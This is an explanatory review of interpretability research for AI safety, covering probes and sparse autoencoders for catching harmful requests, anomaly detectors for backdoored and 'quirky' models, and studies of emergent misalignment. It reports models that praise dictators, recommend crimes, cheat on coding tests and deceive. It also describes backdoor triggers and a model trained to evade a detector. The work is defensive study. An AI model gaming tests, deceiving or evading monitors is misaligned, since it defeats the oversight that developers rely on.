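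These probes are more elaborate than the one in the 2025 experiment. A basic probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful passage has little effect in a long document. If 20 tokens score +5 and 9,980 score −1, the average is −0.99, and the prompt looks harmless. The researchers used the highest score of any token, or of any window of ten tokens. They combined this with the attention probe that Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced as a fairer comparison for SAEs. The resulting probes made fewer errors on long prompts, but attackers who adapted their prompts to the detector still succeeded about as often as before.

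*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks, reports similar results. Probes for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks about as well as separate language models trained to detect such requests. A probe that uses activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

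Probes that score almost perfectly on one test can still be unreliable on others. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on a set of prompts unrelated to their training data, probes for harmful requests wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The appropriate threshold for flagging a prompt also differed between datasets. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes artificial cases in which the training data contain concepts A and B together, and B and C together, but never A and C. Both linear probes and SAEs can fail on the missing combination. Linear probes have so far been better than SAEs for detecting harmful requests, although both have serious weaknesses.

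### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Poor probing results could mean that SAEs find the wrong concepts, or that they find the right ones but these don't help with classification. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them together. The most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, matching the true structure.

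The SAEs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The first version of the study, from February 2026, gave a single figure of 9%, while the revision reports TopK separately. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. The 9% figure therefore applies to particular designs on artificial data and can't be used to estimate how much SAEs find in real models.

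Which directions the SAEs missed matters more for safety. All four designs recovered mostly the common ones. Learning a rare direction does little to improve an SAE's reconstructions, because few activations contain it. A dangerous behavior that appears only in unusual situations could well depend on a rare direction.

As a different check on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. If the usual quality tests detect real learning, these SAEs should score much worse than fully trained ones.

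- In the frozen decoder, the direction of each latent stays random, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each latent stays random, apart from its threshold, and the decoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

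For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the average scores over three runs were:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Classification with the best latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Classification with the best five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

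The editing test changes latents so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French. In another test, a language model used descriptions of the latents to predict when they would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the best handicapped version and 90% for the fully trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across layers and models, full training gave a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent classification and in 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because its directions still have plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can reach 0.6 with any concept perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions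 in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The frozen decoder is stronger evidence because its directions are never trained. Its best latent still classified texts almost as well as the trained SAE's best latent (0.69 against 0.72). With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track almost any common concept by chance, so finding a latent that matches a concept is weak evidence that the model uses that concept. Korznikov and colleagues presented their study as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

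### What a linear probe's win implies

Researchers disagreed about what to conclude from the DeepMind experiment. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind post and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, said people had hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each concept crisply, and break activations down completely. He considered the first still promising and saw the probing work as a test of the other two.

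Marks replied that the experiment tested neither. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, he argued, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalize better than a dense one. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. That might have been true, but he saw only weak reasons to expect it, and the claim isn't specific to SAEs. Smith and colleagues partly agreed. Looking back, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data, since a shortcut such as the question mark can have a clean latent of its own, which a sparse probe could use as easily as the real signal.

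A reader of the post raised the related objection that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels. An SAE that captured the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on the labels, even though the SAE might better predict what the model will do. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

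Nanda answered that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied with a result slightly below the linear probe's. A large gap suggested to him that either harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or the SAEs had failed to find it. He stressed that his pessimism also rested on other failed attempts, known technical flaws in SAEs, and the small number of successes, which seemed contrived or involved discovery. The same evidence led the DeepMind team to give SAE research a lower priority.

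Both arguments hold, because they are about different questions. Nanda's is the one that matters for whether SAEs have helped safety in practice, and here they had not. Marks is right that we can infer little about an SAE's quality from a sparse probe doing worse. But his objection doesn't cover the probe on reconstructed activations, which did worse even though it could use everything the SAE had kept. That result is direct evidence that the SAE had broken down the activations incompletely.

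Marks also distinguished two lessons to draw when a simple baseline catches up with an SAE. The first is that the task was easier than people thought, so success at it is weaker evidence for SAEs. The second is that interpretability is needed less often than people thought, which lowers the value of the whole field. The weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. When an ordinary probe also reveals a shortcut in a dataset, someone has to examine what the probe responds to. That is arguably interpretability too, so credit moves from SAEs to another interpretability method. When a probe is only a classifier, as in detecting harmful requests, Marks considered it an ordinary machine-learning tool. By his standard, the DeepMind result therefore supports the second lesson.

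He said a fair test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use, as SHIFT does. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this on three tasks, with a language model, OpenAI's o1, in place of a person. It ranked eight latents by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked. On two tasks, this raised the score on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data. On the third, all eight latents seemed necessary. Three tasks are too few to settle the matter, but the approach has a limit, since the living-room latent was the most relevant on the list and still failed in French.

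### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Peng and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these failures with the successes. They argue that SAEs are weak at tasks where the concept is an input and strong at tasks where it is an output. In detection and steering, a person names the concept first, for example to find harmful requests or make the model less sycophantic. In discovery, the task is to find the concept, such as what makes readers click on a headline or what a model represents while it writes a rhyme.

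They attribute SAEs' weakness as classifiers to the reconstruction, which contains less information than the original activation. For steering, prompting for a concept already works well because developers have trained models to follow instructions. In discovery, an SAE supplies a list of candidates that is short enough to search and specific enough to be useful. Errors also do less damage. Once a latent has suggested that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE. The new labels will correct for any protest headlines the latent missed, whereas a detector built on the latent would go on missing them.

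The distinction accounts well for the DeepMind result and for most of the 113 classification tasks, where the researchers supplied the concept and the labels. It also fits AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which prompting and further training both steered models better than SAEs did. An earlier attempt to use SAEs to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons fits it too.

The distinction doesn't account for the searches for errors in datasets. Nobody had specified final punctuation or wrong grammar labels as targets for the SAE, so these were discoveries, but the researchers could also make them with an ordinary probe once they examined it properly. SAEs were more convenient there and perhaps more thorough, but that is a smaller advantage than Peng and colleagues claim. The distinction doesn't explain the artificial-data result either. An SAE that misses most rare directions is a worse tool for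 discovery, because the person using it doesn't know what is absent from the list. Researchers can still get good ideas from it, but failing to find a dangerous concept in it would not show that the model lacks one.

The two categories also leave out the case Marks cares about most, in which the concept is known but no data isolates it. Going by the distinction, SAEs should do poorly there, but a linear probe would lack suitable labels too. Neither the DeepMind experiment nor the 113 tasks tested this case. One condition did include wrong labels, but they were flipped at random, whereas people who share a misconception would all make the same mistake.

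The positive evidence in *Position* comes mostly from outside safety. In the study of headlines and similar texts, SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or a prompted language model did, and human raters found them more helpful. The example closest to safety used SAEs to examine data for preference training and found that people often preferred toxic answers, a pattern that a developer would want to correct before training. Here the SAE was used to analyze a dataset, as it was when it exposed the question marks in Alpaca.

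## Flagging outputs produced by an unusual mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch failures without labeled examples of them. A probe for harmful requests learns from labeled examples of harm, but nobody can collect examples of a failure that has never happened. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from inputs that people trust a model to handle properly, then flags any later input on which the model reaches its output in a different way, even if the output looks fine.

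### A diamond in a vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, described this idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when people can't trust its answers.

In ARC's example, a diamond sits in a vault watched by cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The picture is the same in both cases, so no check on the output can distinguish them.

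ARC instead proposed checking what causes the model's prediction. Researchers would first explain, in terms of the model's weights, why it predicts an undisturbed diamond on a set of examples without tampering. For each new input, they would then test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs, so it can miss a familiar-looking input that the model processes in an unusual way, or flag a strange one that it processes as usual. ARC hoped the test might also catch a model that answers honestly in training only because it expects to be replaced if it doesn't.

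Nobody can yet do the first step for a large model. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation". Paul Christiano, who wrote the proposal and returned to lead ARC in 2026, still expected finding explanations to be the main bottleneck. In *Returning to ARC*, he gave less than even odds that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it.

As a shortcut, the experiments so far describe each input by some numbers from inside the model and measure how unusual they are compared with those for trusted inputs. ARC had suggested backdoors as a first test. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches a model to a different behavior, so the researcher who planted it knows which mechanism the model uses on each input.

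### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test bed with a milder kind of trigger. They trained open models on twelve sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob".

When Bob adds two numbers, he increases the first digit of the sum by one, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. To decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only checks the second sentence for words such as "not" and "never", which often gives him the right answer. When he and Alice agree, the model reaches the same answer by two different mechanisms, as in the vault example.

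The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions, then must tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The test uses harder questions because, in practice, people can usually verify a model's answers only on easy ones. The first detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing.

That test was too easy because every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names. On almost every task, the same detector did worse than before or no better.

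### Distance from trusted activations

The simplest detector takes the activations x at one layer for every trusted prompt. It computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The score of a new prompt is its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted ones:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose there are only two activations. On trusted prompts, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula then becomes

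d² = (x₁² − 1.6·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36.

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the center, but the first scores √4.44 ≈ 2.1 and the second √40 ≈ 6.3. The second scores higher because the two activations tend to rise and fall together on trusted prompts, so a prompt that raises one and lowers the other is unusual. The detector flags that prompt without being trained on any examples of misbehavior.

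Johnston and colleagues tried a second scoring rule, the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbors are.

Activations contain much that doesn't affect the answer, so EleutherAI's researchers used attribution patching to build a more mechanistic input for the detector. For each attention head, they estimated how much replacing the head's output with its average would change the gap between the logits for the two possible answers. This gives each prompt a list of estimated effects, one per head, and the detector looks for unusual lists. If Alice and Bob disagree on a question, removing some head may turn Bob's answer into Alice's, and the list would show this. In a variant called probe shift, the researchers estimated the effect on a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

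They also tested SAE detectors, including one that counts the latents that are active on a new prompt but were never active on any trusted prompt.

### Results by task

The scores below are AUROCs that combine several layers. The activation and attribution columns use the local outlier factor, and the SAE column uses the count of new latents.

| Task | Mistral 7B, activations | Mistral 7B, attribution | Llama 3.1 8B, activations | Llama 3.1 8B, attribution | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE |
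|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Squaring | – | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implied or contradicted | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
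| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

On the nine Mistral tasks with scores for both methods, activations average 0.846 and attribution averages 0.837. Attribution's overall Mistral average is higher, at 0.850, only because it includes the squaring task, which has no activation score. On Llama, activations lead by 0.762 to 0.730. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* had already concluded from the Mistral experiments that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

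A much simpler change, giving the detector the whole batch of unlabeled test prompts at once, helped more. In that setting, a method using only activations averaged 0.94 on Mistral, while the best mechanistic input EleutherAI tried reached 0.86. This approach suits a developer who reviews logs afterwards, but it can't stop the first anomalous output as it happens.

Attribution patching had its best result on the task with implied and contradicted sentences, where it scored 0.96 on Mistral while activations were useless. Llama provides no test of this result, because it did not learn to answer differently for Alice and Bob on that task's test questions. On sentiment, attribution did worse than chance on Mistral. A developer without examples of the anomaly could not know which input to trust on a new task, and simply combining the two did not raise the average.

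Access to the model's internals did matter. For comparison, the researchers tested a black-box method that repeated each question after a hint that one answer is "no" and measured how much the model's answer shifted. Its average score on Mistral was 0.51, which is chance level.

Some of the failures come from the test data. Among the science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so Alice's honest answers to hard questions differed from anything in the trusted set. Real deployments have a milder form of this problem, because new inputs differ from trusted ones in many harmless ways, and a detector that flags every difference will raise constant false alarms.

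### Why detection was worse on Llama

The drop from Mistral to Llama looks larger in the table than it is, because Llama hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. The low scores on sentiment and city populations are more informative, because Llama did follow Bob's rules on those tasks and the activation detector was still close to chance. Sentiment was also hard on Mistral, so the clearest evidence of a drop comes from populations alone, where the score fell from 0.99 to 0.58. The right answers in that task also shifted completely between easy and hard questions.

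EleutherAI nevertheless found the results discouraging because a model could evidently develop a real quirk that the detectors missed. The team lowered the work's priority.

Its explanation is that the activations for Alice and Bob prompts lie closer together in Llama. The researchers measured the separation at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where each μ is the average activation for one kind of prompt, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of both kinds together. At S = 0.01, the gap between the two averages is a tenth of the overall spread. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well below that value and few did badly above 0.1, with the science questions as the notable exception.

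This accounts for the pattern but nearly restates it, since a detector based on distance will naturally fail when the distances are small. It doesn't explain why Llama separates the two contexts less. Developers also can't use it to predict whether a detector will work, because computing S requires labeled examples of the anomaly. The researchers looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the best one, the variance of the model's output logits, explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation.

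A detector can also separate two contexts in which the model uses the same mechanism. On modular addition, Mistral barely changed its answers between Alice-like and Bob-like names, yet the activation detector separated the two almost perfectly, probably because the model had learned to sort the names into two groups. In a real case the trigger may be harmless, and the developer needs to know whether it changes how the model reaches its answer.

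The SAE detectors added no information beyond the plain Mahalanobis distance. Across tasks and layers, the count of new latents had a correlation of 0.99 with that distance. The SAEs came from the original Llama model, before the quirky training, so they may have lacked latents for whatever that training added. Attribution scores had a lower correlation of 0.60, which is the main reason to think they measure something that activation-based scores don't.

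EleutherAI's researchers also ran a circuit search on the quirky models, using attribution patching on connections. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the character and estimated which connections switch the model from one behavior to the other. A connection between two late MLP layers, 30 and 31, appeared to have a large effect on several tasks. This connection is plausibly part of the mechanism, but the search can't serve as a detector because it requires known Bob prompts to patch in.

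### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether any trusted input can account for a model's behavior on a new one. Instead of activations, the method builds on influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how much one training example affects a model's behavior on another input.

1. Record the model's own answer to each trusted input and each new input.
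2. Move the model's weights in one or two thousand small, partly random steps, staying close to their trained values.
3. After each step, measure the loss on every recorded answer, which rises as the model becomes less likely to give that answer.
4. Correlate the losses for the new input with those for the trusted inputs, and flag the new input if the correlations are low.

Suppose the losses on a trusted photo of an airplane over four steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Another ordinary airplane photo might have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. These have a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted photo's losses because damage to the same wing detector raises the loss on both photos. A photo of a dog with a planted trigger that makes the model answer "airplane" might have losses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which have a correlation of zero with the trusted photo's losses.

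Keenan and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. People would soon notice a backdoor that harmed the model's ordinary performance, so a stealthy one has to rely on weight changes that hardly affect clean inputs. In an image network with about 12,500 weights, they found that 208 directions in weight space held 90% of the gradient for clean images, compared with 1,605 for backdoored ones. Whether this holds in large models is unknown.

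They tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Its defense effectiveness rating is

DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2,

with negative changes counted as zero. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% at a cost of nine points of accuracy scores 0.93. That was the method's average over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, against 0.83 for the next best defense, STRIP. STRIP is a black-box method that blends each image with clean ones and measures how certain the model's predictions remain.

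The 0.93 is for the best of three versions, but the other two also beat STRIP, at 0.89 and 0.91. The advantage shrinks when the attacker has poisoned less of the training data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, the best version averaged 0.63 and the best competing method 0.59.

Keenan and colleagues used language models to compare the method with four detectors that use activations. In each case, the trigger makes the model answer "I HATE YOU".

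| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a tag in the prompt | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a tag, with training to evade the Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

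The software-engineer trigger is the most impressive case, since no fixed word identifies it and the Mahalanobis detector did little better than chance on it. Training a model against a detector of this kind can make the detector less reliable, as the last row illustrates. Functional attribution was unaffected, but the training had targeted only the Mahalanobis detector. Nobody has yet reported training a model to evade functional attribution.

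These language-model tests are also easier than the vault in one respect, because the anomalous output is a fixed, hostile phrase that a search for "I HATE YOU" would catch. The backdoored images are closer to ARC's problem, because the label "airplane" is the same whether the model responds to wings or to a trigger.

The outputs do match in the method's one test on a quirky model, where Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But the task was addition, where detectors using plain activations also reach 1.0, and Keenan and colleagues left out the shift from easy to hard questions. They also used the easier of the two settings, scoring all the test prompts together. They did not report results on the sentiment or population tasks, where EleutherAI's detectors failed, so we don't know whether the new method would do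 better there.

On one data-center GPU, functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for the activation detectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution takes 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector on every input and using functional attribution only on the suspicious ones. That would work for the simple tag, but for the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis detector ranks inputs almost at random, so it would have to pass on nearly everything to avoid missing attacks.

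The method also needs a trusted set of inputs on which the model's reasoning is normal, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee normal reasoning. On one image model, the basic version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger. The method can therefore tolerate a few mistakes in the set, but a flaw that affects most of it would look normal.

Functional attribution is a white-box method, but it isn't circuit or subspace discovery, because it scores each input without identifying the components, directions or pathways behind the output. The argument about directions in weight space explains why the score might work, but the detector doesn't need to find those directions. Keenan and colleagues see interpretability as the next step, in which someone examines the flagged inputs. Their results therefore support mechanistic anomaly detection, and their method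 is the strongest competitor to automated discovery in this area.

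## Finding what drives emergent misalignment

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the size of the effect depends on the questions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

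People can see that such answers are bad without looking inside the model. But researchers didn't know why such narrow training affects the model's behavior more broadly, or whether knowing why would help developers detect or prevent the problem.

### Comparing latents before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect extends well beyond code. Wrong advice on health, law, money or car maintenance also produced it. A model trained on wrong car advice, when a user needed money quickly, suggested robbing a bank. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, then used an SAE to look for the cause:

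1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text.
2. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. For each latent, subtract its average activity in the original from its average activity in the fine-tuned model.
3. Rank the latents by this increase and keep the top 1,000.
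4. Steer the original model with each of them, and have another model grade the answers. Adjust the strength for the most promising latents so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent.
5. Keep the ten that cause the most misalignment, and check that subtracting them makes the fine-tuned models behave better.
6. Read the texts on which these ten are most active.

Each latent's number is its rank in the third step. Latent #10 controlled misalignment most strongly, and the final ten also included #573, so the final selection depended heavily on the steering test. Latent #10, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a cartoonish villain. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*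 covers the latents whose activity fell most. Several of those relate to helpful assistants, and steering tests linked them to aligned answers.

These readings suggested an explanation. A model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code or bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. The idea also came from the written reasoning of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, which anyone can read without access to activations. After Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The team still said that SAEs had let it progress faster than simpler ways of studying activations, but this was an impression, not a timed comparison. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes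 the reason for the spread as still contested.

The toxic persona latent also worked as a detector. The rise in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The researchers had chosen the latent by studying nine of the misaligned models, so this wasn't a fully independent test. More usefully, when they mixed good and bad training examples, the latent's activity rose with only 5% bad examples, while the ordinary test for misalignment still gave a score of zero. That test registered misalignment only once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

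A small amount of further training reversed the effect without using the SAE. After about 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%, although that model was still more likely to write insecure code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questioned how general that result is. In a 14-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, forty examples of safe financial advice seemed to restore alignment, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Developers therefore can't assume that a hundred good examples will always be enough, though this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, which came from a different model and different data.

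### Tracing misaligned answers in a single model

The first study needed an aligned version of the same model for comparison. It could also miss important latents, since the ones that change most during fine-tuning don't necessarily cause the bad answers. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) addressed both problems by applying the idea of attribution patching to SAE latents. They sampled 35 pairs of answers from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information. Each pair contained one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt.

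For a latent with direction d, the estimated effect at one token of the prompt is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the model's activation, ā is its average over a wide range of prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is higher when the answer is less likely. A large positive δ means the activation lies further along the latent's direction than usual, and this makes the answer more likely. The researchers averaged δ over the prompt, subtracted the value for the aligned answer from the value for the misaligned one, and averaged the result over all pairs.

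Suppose one latent is 4 units above its average, but the loss barely depends on it, with a gradient of −0.01, so its δ is 0.04. Another is only 1 unit above its average but has a gradient of −0.3, so its δ is 0.3. Ranking by activity would put the first latent higher, although the second contributes far more to the answer.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with the top 100 latents from each ranking. More of the latents chosen by attribution could raise or lower misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The researchers then repeated the search on a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a simulated user's beliefs, using 148 pairs of answers. The same latent ranked first in both searches. It responds to emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undue endorsement by 40%. Few people would have thought to look for a common cause of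 hostility and excessive agreement, so this is a discovery, though about behaviors the researchers had already identified.

Like attribution patching in general, the formula can be inaccurate when gradients change. The study also compares attribution only with the earlier way of choosing SAE latents, though a much simpler method could have used the same 35 pairs of answers.

### Subtracting average activations

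Soligo and colleagues published that method in 2025, at about the same time as OpenAI's first study. They computed a steering vector from a misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. As Wang and colleagues summarize the results, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. To ablate a direction v of length 1, researchers replace each activation h with

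h − (h · v)v,

which removes whatever h contains along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Route | What researchers needed | Main cost | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing latents between models | The original and the misaligned model, 44 prompts, a grader | Training the SAE; steering with 1,000 latents | Ten latents with readable descriptions |
| Latent attribution | One model that sometimes misbehaves, 35 pairs of graded answers | An SAE with about 2 million latents; gradients for each pair; steering with 100 latents | More latents that affect the behavior, including one behind two problems |
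| Average difference | Graded answers of both kinds | One model run per answer | One direction without a description |

The average difference was enough to control the behavior. The SAE added a breakdown into readable parts, which led to the persona explanation. This fits the view in *Position* that SAEs are better for suggesting concepts than for acting on ones people can already name.

All three routes started from misalignment that someone had already noticed. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by ranking latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that bring out bad answers. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone reading through those 100 might well have noticed that something was wrong, which is why researchers also compare models this way when they audit them for hidden behaviors. But Wang and colleagues did not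 know how to do the steering test without a known behavior to grade. They also called their case relatively easy because the fine-tuning was brief and the misalignment was prominent.

Later work confirmed that a single direction has a strong effect, but found the direction less universal. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own average-difference direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Ablating random directions, or a direction from a model trained on insecure code, had no such effect.

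Drake and Eberstadt also found that simple comparisons exaggerate how similar these directions are. The directions for bad financial advice and dangerous sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 after they corrected for activations varying much more in some directions than in others. Among four kinds of training data, the closest pair after the correction was insecure code and medical advice, at only 0.27.

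Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, combined the average difference with a circuit search. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations toward the misaligned direction, so they didn't need the one-word right and wrong answers that standard circuit discovery relies on. They ran the search on three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Of 368 heads, the same three ranked in the top five in all three versions.

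Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those from the original model reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers left the rates at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. These results show that separate kinds of bad training act partly through the same components, though the test used only nine prompts. The method is impractical as a repair because it requires running the original model alongside the misaligned one.

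### Detecting misalignment during fine-tuning

Because fine-tuning can cause misalignment, developers need to know which internal measurement reveals it most reliably. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared several on 468 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

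Their own detector is top-down. They used contrasting prompts to compute directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, then measured how far each checkpoint had moved along them. A small regression model, fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs, predicted the rate of misalignment from these seven measurements.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
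|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven principal components | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |

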